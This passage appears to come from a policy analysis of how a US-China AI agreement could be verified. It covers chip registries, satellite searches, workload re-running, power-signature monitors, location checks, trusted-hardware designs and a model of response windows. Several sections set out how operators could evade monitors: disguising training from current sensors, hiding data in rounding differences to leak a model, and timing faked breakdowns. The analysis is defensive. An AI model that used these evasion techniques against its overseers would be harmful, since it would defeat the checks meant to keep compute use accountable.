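Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 32,000 H100s, so a country with an undeclared stock that size could break the agreement in three months. Huawei's 910C has roughly three-quarters of the H100's total processing performance, so about 42,000 of them could do the same if they ran equally efficiently.

A stock of 32,000 H100s would cost almost $1 billion at $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues use. The smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up moved at least $160 million worth of chips, or about 5,000 at that price. Six networks of that size could have supplied all 32,000.

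The number of chips needed to break an agreement depends on its limit on training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four set a training limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, which is what 320 to 320,000 H100s could perform in 90 days. Scher and colleagues, who propose the lowest limit, would allow no more than 16 H100s together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to reach the lower level at which training requires approval.

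Even if Chinese inspectors had located every AI chip in America, they would still need to know what the chips were computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre by computing power, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. If all of them could work efficiently on one training run, they would reach 10^26 operations in two days.

### Finding the chips

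AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Inspectors could compare a chip plant's output with the memory it buys, and watch what leaves the building, much as American inspectors once watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory.

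A registry would then record each chip's serial number, owner and location until the chip was destroyed. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors visit a random sample of registered chips to confirm their recorded locations. They might exempt people who own only a few chips.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million can be traced only to China in general. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the remaining owners but might leave about a million chips unaccounted for, roughly thirty times the stock in the example. Even a known owner may not reveal where the chips are.

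Export controls complicate the count. A Chinese company that registered smuggled chips would be giving American officials evidence of a crime, so Washington would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for an honest declaration. American inspectors would also want records from the Chinese plants that make AI chips. Chinese inspectors would want TSMC's records, but Beijing does not recognise the government of Taiwan, so the records might have to reach them through a third country.

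Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, see an advantage in export controls because they keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. This helps with countries outside the agreement, but less with China, because part of its chip supply is smuggled.

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors examine data centres during construction to check for secret rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Several proposals also include challenge inspections, in which one side can demand to see a suspicious site that the other has not declared.

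Satellite images can help inspectors decide which sites to visit. A large data centre needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Epoch AI combines images of that equipment with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity, as described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 32,000 would draw about 32. They cite a test in which software that searches satellite images for data centres recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

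Small data centres are hard to identify from their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Electricity records don't reliably identify data centres either, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw large amounts of power day and night.

A single site with 32,000 chips is therefore large enough to see, but somebody still has to notice and identify it. Epoch AI's public catalogue covers facilities with only 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts and often cannot tell who is using the ones it finds. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide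 a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 32,000-chip site.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips instead of searching for buildings. They add that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several data centres, so a search for one enormous building may miss the run.

People can reveal what satellites can't. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254, according to Baker and colleagues. Suppose each person who knew of a violation had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With n people, the chance of at least one report would be

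1 − 0.99^n

That comes to 94 per cent for 287 people but 18 per cent for 20. Real employees influence one another, and a government would choose them carefully for a secret project, so the true figures could be much lower. The figures will also fall if AI systems do more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, rewards for accurate reports, and narrow questions that limit what else employees might disclose. A Chinese engineer who answered an American inspector's questions could be prosecuted for espionage, as could an American who confided in a Chinese inspector. Both countries would need to change their laws before such a programme could be of much use.

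### Re-running a declared workload

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips compute, and do so without copying the models. The operator can help by committing to a description of its work before it knows which parts the inspectors will check.

A company might declare that its data centre spent March answering customers' questions with a certain model. It would give inspectors a hash, a short string of characters computed from the model and the code. Any change to either would produce a different string, and nobody could feasibly reconstruct them from the string. The hash therefore commits the company to its account of which model and code it ran, without revealing the model.

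The next step is to record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes devices that would be placed on every data cable between the computers and the outside world. They would hash the questions coming in and the answers going out. The company would store the data, and inspectors would receive only the timestamped hashes.

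Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The company sends the corresponding questions and answers to a secure facility, where computers hash them again to confirm that nobody has altered them. The facility then runs the declared model on the same questions and compares its answers with the recorded ones. The inspectors learn whether the answers match but don't see the model or the customers' conversations.

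To check training, the facility would rerun part of it. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The facility would start from one checkpoint, train with the declared data and code, and see whether the result approximately matched the next checkpoint. Baker and colleagues suggest extra tests to make records harder to fake, such as checking that the order of the training data was truly random.

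A modest number of checks can cover an enormous amount of work. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors choose k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, however many records there are. If 1 per cent were false, 320 checks would give the same chance.

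Re-running a sample can show that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors therefore also need to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours each day. If the declared work needs only 1.63 million, the missing 770,000 are equivalent to 32,000 chips running all day, as many as in the hidden stock.

The subtraction is harder in practice because inspectors have to know how long the declared work should take. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips can run at anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their maximum speed, depending on the task and the software. An inefficient program run honestly would therefore look much like an efficient one run alongside hidden work. Power meters can help tell the two apart, but only within a margin of error.

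Inspectors who compare answers also have to allow for small differences, because chips round numbers slightly differently when conditions change and an honest operator's results may not match exactly. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining weakness of their design. This weakness may shrink, because the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large model produce identical results each time with little apparent loss of speed.

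Nobody has built the recording device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The device would be useful only if all data leaving the building passed through the monitored cables, and inspectors would have to confirm that separately. The operator would also have to keep its customers' conversations for as long as the agreement required, a serious loss of privacy even if no foreign official ever read them.

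### Telling training from serving users

Under a cap on training, inspectors may only need to know that a data centre is serving users and not training a new model, rather than exactly what it computes. The two use chips differently. Training updates the model's weights after each batch of data, and this rhythm shows in the electric current. Serving users means reading their requests and generating answers without updating the weights.

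Ansari reported in April 2026 that software could identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but that nobody had systematically tested it against operators who tried to hide the training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) have since begun such tests in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They recorded the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training, serving and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. When they tried four ways of disguising training, an improved version detected at least 99 per cent of it in three cases but less in the fourth.

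In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor that learned only what permitted work looked like in a GPU's supply current and raised an alarm at anything else, so he did not have to predict every way of disguising forbidden work. He hid 188 short periods of training among ordinary serving on one H200, and the monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. The method depends on clean recordings of the permitted work. If those are faulty, the monitor can miss training without any sign that it has failed.

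These are good results, but Kimpson tested a single chip running a tiny model, with 168 million weights, and real data centres are far larger. His monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, and inspectors could look for patterns across many chips before reacting. Still, the monitor may be unusable on thousands of chips without further development.

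A single power meter for the whole building would need far less equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that such a meter could detect training in which all the chips update the model together, and that hiding this training would be expensive. The evidence comes from a simulation, and nobody has repeated the result at a real site.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, whereas a chip serving users sends out little more than text. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but restrict each group's outside connection. The chips could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would take only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have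 to see any code.

Neither approach can show whether a permitted model is safe. Both are also less useful if an agreement has to cover later stages of training, in which a model generates answers and learns from them, because generating those answers resembles serving users.

### Authenticating test results

A limit on releasing dangerous models depends on tests. A government that receives a rival's test results has reason to ask which model produced them, because a company could have tested a weaker model than the one it released.

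A hash of a model's weights, which serves as a fingerprint, can help link the model that was tested to the one the company releases. The company commits to the hash before the test. The test then runs on chips with Confidential Computing, a security feature that lets two parties combine secret data in a program both have approved, without either seeing the other's data. The chip signs the test result and the hash together. After the release, inspectors re-run a random sample of users' questions on the tested model and check that its answers match the recorded ones.

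The company's model stays private, and the inspectors' questions can too. If the questions leaked, they might help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test. The inspectors may learn only whether the model passed. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, but those partners had little reason to attack each other's equipment. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government, so rivals would first have to agree on whose hardware to trust.

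A signed result proves that a particular model passed a particular test, but not that the test was good, and researchers still don't know how to test for many dangerous abilities. It also can't settle what counts as a "safe" answer, which Chinese regulators define partly in political terms. The two governments would have to agree on the tests and on what a safe answer is before authentication could be of much use.

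### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself. Using several helps because a cheater must escape them all. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5 per cent.

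Most of the technical layers are not ready. This table combines the assessments of Baker and colleagues, Ansari, Scher and Thiergart, and Cankaya and colleagues:

| Method | Readiness | Main cost | What the operator reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Usable now, if governments grant access | Staff, and foreigners inside sensitive sites | Building layout, number and type of chips |
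| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Low, since companies already keep them | Who uses how much computing |
| Satellite images and power data | Usable now for large sites | Low | Location and approximate size |
| Whistleblower programmes | Usable soon, with legal protection | Low | Whatever employees report |
| Telling training from serving | Usable with cooperative operators, less certain with others | Up to one sensor per chip | The kind of work, but not its content |
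| Recording traffic and re-running samples | Designs and partial tests | A secure facility and years of stored data | Very little, if the facility is secure |
| Authenticated test results | Small trials | Chips that both governments trust | Whether the model passed |
| Meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | New chips | How much computing took place |

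Methods that are ready tend to require a lot of access, while those that would best protect secrets need more research. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring could take millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Replacing chips whose built-in security proved inadequate would cost far more than either option, about $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

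Researchers disagree about whether an agreement could be verified in the near future. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Scher and colleagues claim that the halt they propose would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart had written that most methods needed years of research. Both of Scher's statements can be true because inspectors can substitute for missing technology. Under the halt, inspectors would have continuous access to the chips at first, and operators would switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. It is unclear whether either government would accept this. Scher, Thiergart and Scher's co-authors on the halt proposal all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher and colleagues warn in the proposal that superintelligence could cause human extinction,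 and so they consider very intrusive inspections justified.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, argues that an ideal scheme would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Its main study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. One of the study's proposals is a "digital perimeter" that records a data centre's traffic, an idea that Cankaya and colleagues developed into their device.

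Researchers also disagree about which task is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten call the search for hidden chips the weakest link, and think inspectors could control declared sites because they can always have the power cut off as a last resort. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about finding hidden chips. They rely on tracking chips from the factory, along with informants and intelligence agencies, and treat satellite images as a supplement. The views differ partly because Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens as the number needed for a dangerous model falls.

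On the present evidence, Koopmanschap and Barten have the stronger case for an agreement that begins soon. Tracking new chips cannot locate a million old ones, and nobody has shown how many people would report a secret project in either country. A first agreement could avoid the problem by covering only a few named data centres. Inspectors could count the chips there, monitor their power use and re-run some of the work without proving that no other chips existed. Both governments would gain practice with the equipment while a failure would do them little harm, though either could still train a forbidden model elsewhere.

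## Verification when neither side trusts the other's hardware

Even at a few named data centres, each government has to decide whether to believe readings from equipment it did not build. American companies design the leading AI chips, so a Chinese official has reason to fear that a monitor inside one would also serve American intelligence. Washington can ask Nvidia how many chips it sold and to whom, but it has no such source for Huawei's chips.

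### Location checks and the H20

The two governments have already quarrelled over one kind of built-in monitor, the location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret code that no other chip has, and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time t between question and answer limits how far away the chip can be:

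distance ≤ speed of light × t / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Sanya, on China's southern coast, is about 2,000 kilometres away, too far to answer in time. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of this check, with several dozen servers around the world, would cost less than $1 million over several years. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's cryptographic key could fake its location, for example by answering from Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

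In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed for tracking. He wanted regulators to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in the House that month, concentrates on location. The bill's August 2025 text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export, starting within a year of the bill becoming law.

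On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get in. Washington had let Nvidia resume sales of the chip to China about two weeks earlier. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

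The regulator's statement gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, and Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But American politicians had supplied Beijing's argument. Foster had described functions that Nvidia's chips could support, not functions they already had. A Chinese buyer who can't inspect a chip's internal software can't be sure whether those functions are already there.

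In March 2026 a US House committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that prototypes were already working on H100s. In November Foster said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

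On 30 November, days before Congress questioned its chief executive about smuggling, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows which chips they have and where, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. On 3 December, the last senator whose approval the Act's supporters needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

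That would make it harder to use the same technology in a safety agreement. A July 2025 draft of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* calls for American technology to underpin the world's AI in order to advance "the foreign policy and national security objectives of the United States". Chipmakers would have to tell the US government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A Chinese official who accepted this check as neutral would also be helping Washington enforce its export controls.

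Chinese companies with smuggled chips would try to disable the check, so it would be least reliable on the chips American inspectors most need to find. It would also give Beijing no information about Colossus 2 in Memphis, because the Act covers only exported chips. The Act's coverage of China is shrinking, because Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed H200s there, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

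Some Americans share part of the Chinese worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, including those of allies. Newsroom America reports that companies could comply with the bill through facility inspections or written attestations instead of signals from the chip. If the Commerce Department relied on those methods, engineers from both countries could still develop location signals for an agreement without linking them to export enforcement.

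### How much an inspection can reveal

The H20 dispute is an instance of a much older problem. Rivals often build weapons even though limiting them would save both sides money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this happens because inspection that reveals enough to expose cheating often also makes the inspected state easier to attack.

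The payoffs used earlier show how this can happen. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each government, successful cheating 5 and an open race 2. If inspectors catch cheating in time with probability d, cheating is worth

5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d

This is less than 4 only if d is above one third. Let E be the harm a government expects from the secrets an inspection exposes. It will accept the inspection only if 4 − E is greater than 2, so E must be below 2. Satellite images might give a d of 0.2 and an E of almost 0, but that d is too low to deter cheating. Free access to every computer might give a d of 0.95 and an E of 3, so the government would refuse it. The agreement needs a method between these two, such as one with a d of 0.6 and an E of 1.

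Whether a government can accept checks on its hardware depends on what it thinks its rival will do with the information. If misuse of location data would harm China five times as much as the checks would benefit it, China could accept them as long as it put the chance of misuse below 20%. A law that requires American officials to use the same data against Chinese buyers raises that chance to nearly 100%.

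Coe and Vaynman's cases include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because it feared their findings could help American forces locate Saddam Hussein and his guards. American spies had in fact worked undercover on the inspection teams, as US officials acknowledged in 1999.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to technologies with both civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is widely embedded. Cooperation is least likely when a technology has both features, which they call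 a dead zone. Battleships had neither feature, which helped the naval powers to limit them in 1922.

Inspectors would struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI, because the same chips can train a model for a hospital or an air force and will draw power in much the same way. They are more likely to be able to tell training from serving users, and a large training run from a small one. An agreement that limits the size of training runs, whoever the customer is, therefore needs less intrusive inspection than one that limits military AI.

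How severe the trade-off is depends on which secret is at risk. Model weights are the worst case, because anyone who copies them has the model permanently. Inspectors rarely need to see the weights, because the hash described earlier identifies a model without revealing it. Most of the danger is at the facility that re-runs samples, since the weights themselves have to be sent there.

Military workloads are harder to protect. An army's queries to a model might reveal which targets it is studying, so neither government is likely to let even a sealed foreign machine process them. The two could exempt a few military data centres and cap the number of chips in them. If the exempt sites held 3,000 H100s in total, a government that secretly used all of them would need about 960 days to reach 10^26 operations, compared with 90 days for 32,000 chips. Inspectors would still have to count the chips,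 but would not need to know what the chips computed.

Data centre locations are sensitive because a rival could bomb or sabotage the buildings. Satellites can already see the largest sites. For smaller ones, a signal-delay check can confirm that a chip is in a certain region without revealing its address. This is enough to show that the chip has not left the country, but inspectors who want to visit would still need the address.

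### How warhead inspectors protect secrets

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. A detector beside a warhead can confirm that the warhead is real, but the radiation it records may also reveal the design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed an information barrier, a device that hides the readings and shows the inspector only a green or red light. It tested whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

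The warhead's owner needed to be sure that the barrier leaked nothing, and the inspector needed to be sure that nobody had rigged its light. Whichever side last had the barrier alone could have altered it. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser offered a partial solution in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements* (2019). They built a barrier using a 1970s processor, whose designers were very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection.

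In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret pattern at all. The owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count, equal to an agreed total minus what a genuine warhead would add. If the total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead would add 1,800 at one detector, the owner loads 3,200. A genuine warhead brings every detector to 5,000, so the inspector sees a flat result and learns nothing about the design, while a fake produces uneven counts. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the suspect item and which to use on a warhead known to be real, so the owner can't adjust the starting counts to suit a fake.

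Re-running a sample of AI work in a sealed facility is a kind of information barrier, because the secret model goes in and only "match" or "no match" comes out. An information barrier for inspecting nuclear warheads can analyse radiation with a processor from the 1970s, but re-running a frontier model takes thousands of recent chips, and one of the two rivals will have designed them.

### Devices that both countries help to design

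AI hardware researchers Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine how rivals could come to trust a monitoring device. In *Part III* of their study, they suggest starting from open-source security chips such as OpenTitan, whose designs anyone can read. But reading a design may not reveal a deliberate weakness. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating random numbers. Aarne and Petrie therefore recommend that American and Chinese engineers justify every design choice to each other, or design the most sensitive parts together from scratch.

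If the engineers can't work together, each country could supply its own security processor. Both processors would perform every check, and the device would lock if their results differed. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie's illustrative cost rises from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10. The two processors would still need a case that neither country could open unnoticed, perhaps two nested cases, one made by each country. Engineers have no mathematical proof that a physical case works as it should, as they do for some software.

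A good design also does not help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each bloc stay at the plant and that devices be assigned at random to testing laboratories and customers. Laboratories would test about one finished device in a thousand extensively, and take some of those apart to compare their circuits with the design. By the same formula as for re-run records, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 0.1 per cent if the factory has altered one device, 63 per cent if it has altered 1,000, and over 99 per cent if it has altered 5,000. Sampling therefore protects well against a secret training run, which needs thousands of altered chips, but hardly protects against the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device may be enough.

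Sampling is cheap, since destroying 100 chips out of 100,000 would cost about $3 million at $30,000 each. But the detection odds assume that laboratories recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips would fall to 39 per cent. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chip production, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker could, for instance, change the chemical treatment of a few transistors without altering the visible circuit.

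### A gateway that needs no shared processor

The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed avoids this problem because it has no processor that both sides must trust. It is also meant to stop a data centre's operator from secretly sending anything out.

Each packet of data leaving a data centre has a header containing technical details such as connection numbers. Some of these numbers are arbitrary, so an operator could use them to hide a message. A component called an active warden overwrites them with random numbers. Since whoever chose the random numbers could also hide messages in them, the two sides choose them together. Each side's machine commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither side can change its number in response. Both machines then reveal their numbers, and the warden combines them.

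The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise encode a message in the gaps between them. Another processor hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the inspectors along a separate fibre. This processor could signal to the inspectors in the same way, so the operator controls a second timing device to prevent it.

At the critical points, a passive splitter, which has no software to corrupt, divides the light in the fibre and gives one side a copy of what the other side's machine has sent. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the warden used the agreed numbers.

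The largest leak that remains is in the model's answers. An operator could exploit the small rounding differences that inspectors have to tolerate, and hide about 0.1 bits in each token, a word or piece of a word. For a site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a stolen or forbidden one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable, like DeepSeek's, could prevent most of this leakage. The operator could also leak a smaller amount by faking breakdowns and encoding data in the moment at which each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 1,000 bits a day, which is enough for a short message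 but far too little for a model.

The gateway makes the results of forbidden training hard to send out along the cables, but it does not prevent the training itself. Guards or cameras would have to ensure that nobody carried a disk out of the building, and specialists would have to look for hidden signals in radio waves, power lines and heat. The design also does not restrict messages going into the data centre. So far Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation at about 39 million bits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built wardens that work at the higher speed, so the gap is less worrying than it looks.

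### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would put a "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip to monitor the instructions and data going in and out. It could count operations, record which data a company used in training, or prove that a certain kind of work did not take place. A sealed case would surround both processors and destroy the secret keys if someone broke in.

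A flexHEG can also enforce rules. In one version, the chip stops working unless a group of governments periodically renews its operating licence. Its designers suggest requiring the consent of all the governments or of a majority. Neither rule would reassure China. The United States could shut down Chinese chips by refusing consent if renewal had to be unanimous, and it might be able to do so with its allies if renewal took a majority. The Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of building this kind of remote shutdown into the H20. Ansari rates such enforcement as politically speculative because of concerns about sovereignty. A version that only records and reports could not stop a violation, but China would have much less to fear from it.

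American officials would worry more about someone opening the device's case, since a Chinese operator would have the device in its own building for years, with government laboratories to help. Researchers have repeatedly broken into SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors meant to keep secrets even from the computer's owner. Ansari argues that a treaty needs hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, which is easier to build than hardware nobody can open. Inspectors could then treat a broken seal as grounds for a wider search.

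Estimates of when flexHEGs could be ready vary. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and attach it to existing chips. Ansari reports that strong physical security could take several years to develop, and that early versions might have weaker protection.

### Hosts and inspectors from other countries

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if the equipment were in a country that both governments trusted. Researchers have proposed a neutral data centre for re-running samples, but Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve. The data centre would hold copies of both countries' most valuable models, making it a target for intelligence services. It would also need advanced chips, which a host such as Singapore can now import only under American licences.

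Cankaya and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the trust needed in the chips. The facility could use the same hardware as the original data centre, surrounded by gateways that would stop even a chip with a backdoor from sending anything out. It could rerun Chinese work on Huawei's chips and American work on Nvidia's. Inspectors would still have to rule out that a chip had falsified the comparison, so a separate, simpler machine should do the comparing.

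Neutral inspectors have a precedent that involved China. The Korean armistice of 1953, which the commander of the Chinese forces signed, created a commission of Swedish, Swiss, Polish and Czechoslovak officers to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or new kinds of weapons. Each side nominated two of the four countries. The commission often split evenly over alleged violations, and its inspections at the ports ended in 1956. An AI inspectorate would do better if both governments had to approve every inspector, and if inspectors only reported measurements and others decided whether there had been a violation.

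The remedies ask the two governments to believe different things:

| Remedy | What China must believe | What the United States must believe | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint or open-source design | American engineers hid no flaw in it | Chinese engineers hid none, and learned no valuable chip secrets | A case that neither country can open unnoticed |
| Random samples taken apart | Nvidia's suppliers could not predict the choice | Nor could Huawei's, and no Chinese plant is missing from the list | Whether laboratories can spot the smallest changes |
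| Gateway | The hashes reveal nothing about its models | Nothing leaves a Chinese site by another route | A full-speed device, and answers that repeat exactly |
| FlexHEG | Washington cannot use it to spy or to switch chips off | A Chinese operator cannot tamper with it undetected | Almost everything beyond the basic components |
| Third-country host or inspectors | The host can resist American pressure | The host can keep Chinese spies out | A country and a facility that both would accept |

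For an agreement that covers only a few data centres, the gateway looks like the best place to start. It works with chips already in use, whoever made them, and lets each government monitor the other's components instead of trusting them. Cankaya and colleagues think one ordinary server, one gateway and one checking machine would be enough for a useful demonstration. American and Chinese specialists could each try to smuggle data past the gateway before either government commits to anything. The demonstration would use no real model, so neither side would risk revealing a secret.

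## How long a verified agreement can hold

Detecting a violation helps a government only during the response window, the time between detecting the violation and losing the ability to respond. Washington could argue with Moscow about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years at little risk, because one radar barely changed the balance between the two arsenals. A government that discovered a secret AI project might have only months before its rival's models overtook its own.

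*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models how this window would change during a pause. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI models for 36 months while continuing safety research. The window opens when one of them starts to cheat. Before it closes, inspectors have to find the cheating and the other government has to restart its own work.

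### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower's progress each month is

a × e^(γt) × φ + δ × gap

The first part is the follower's own research, where a is its initial speed, e^(γt) is the growth of its research capacity after t months, and φ is how much the follower's current models speed up the work. The second part is diffusion, or what the follower learns from the leader, for example through distillation or published algorithms. Diffusion closes a share δ of the capability gap each month, about 10.6 per cent in the main example.

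At first, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. But if the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it catches up, so it slows down and needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposals put the American lead at four to eight months and estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

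During a mutual pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 can therefore do its own research four times as fast as at the start of the pause, and it catches up in 5.74 months. Tests of the two countries' best models would show no change, even though the time to respond had halved.

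### What monitoring has to achieve

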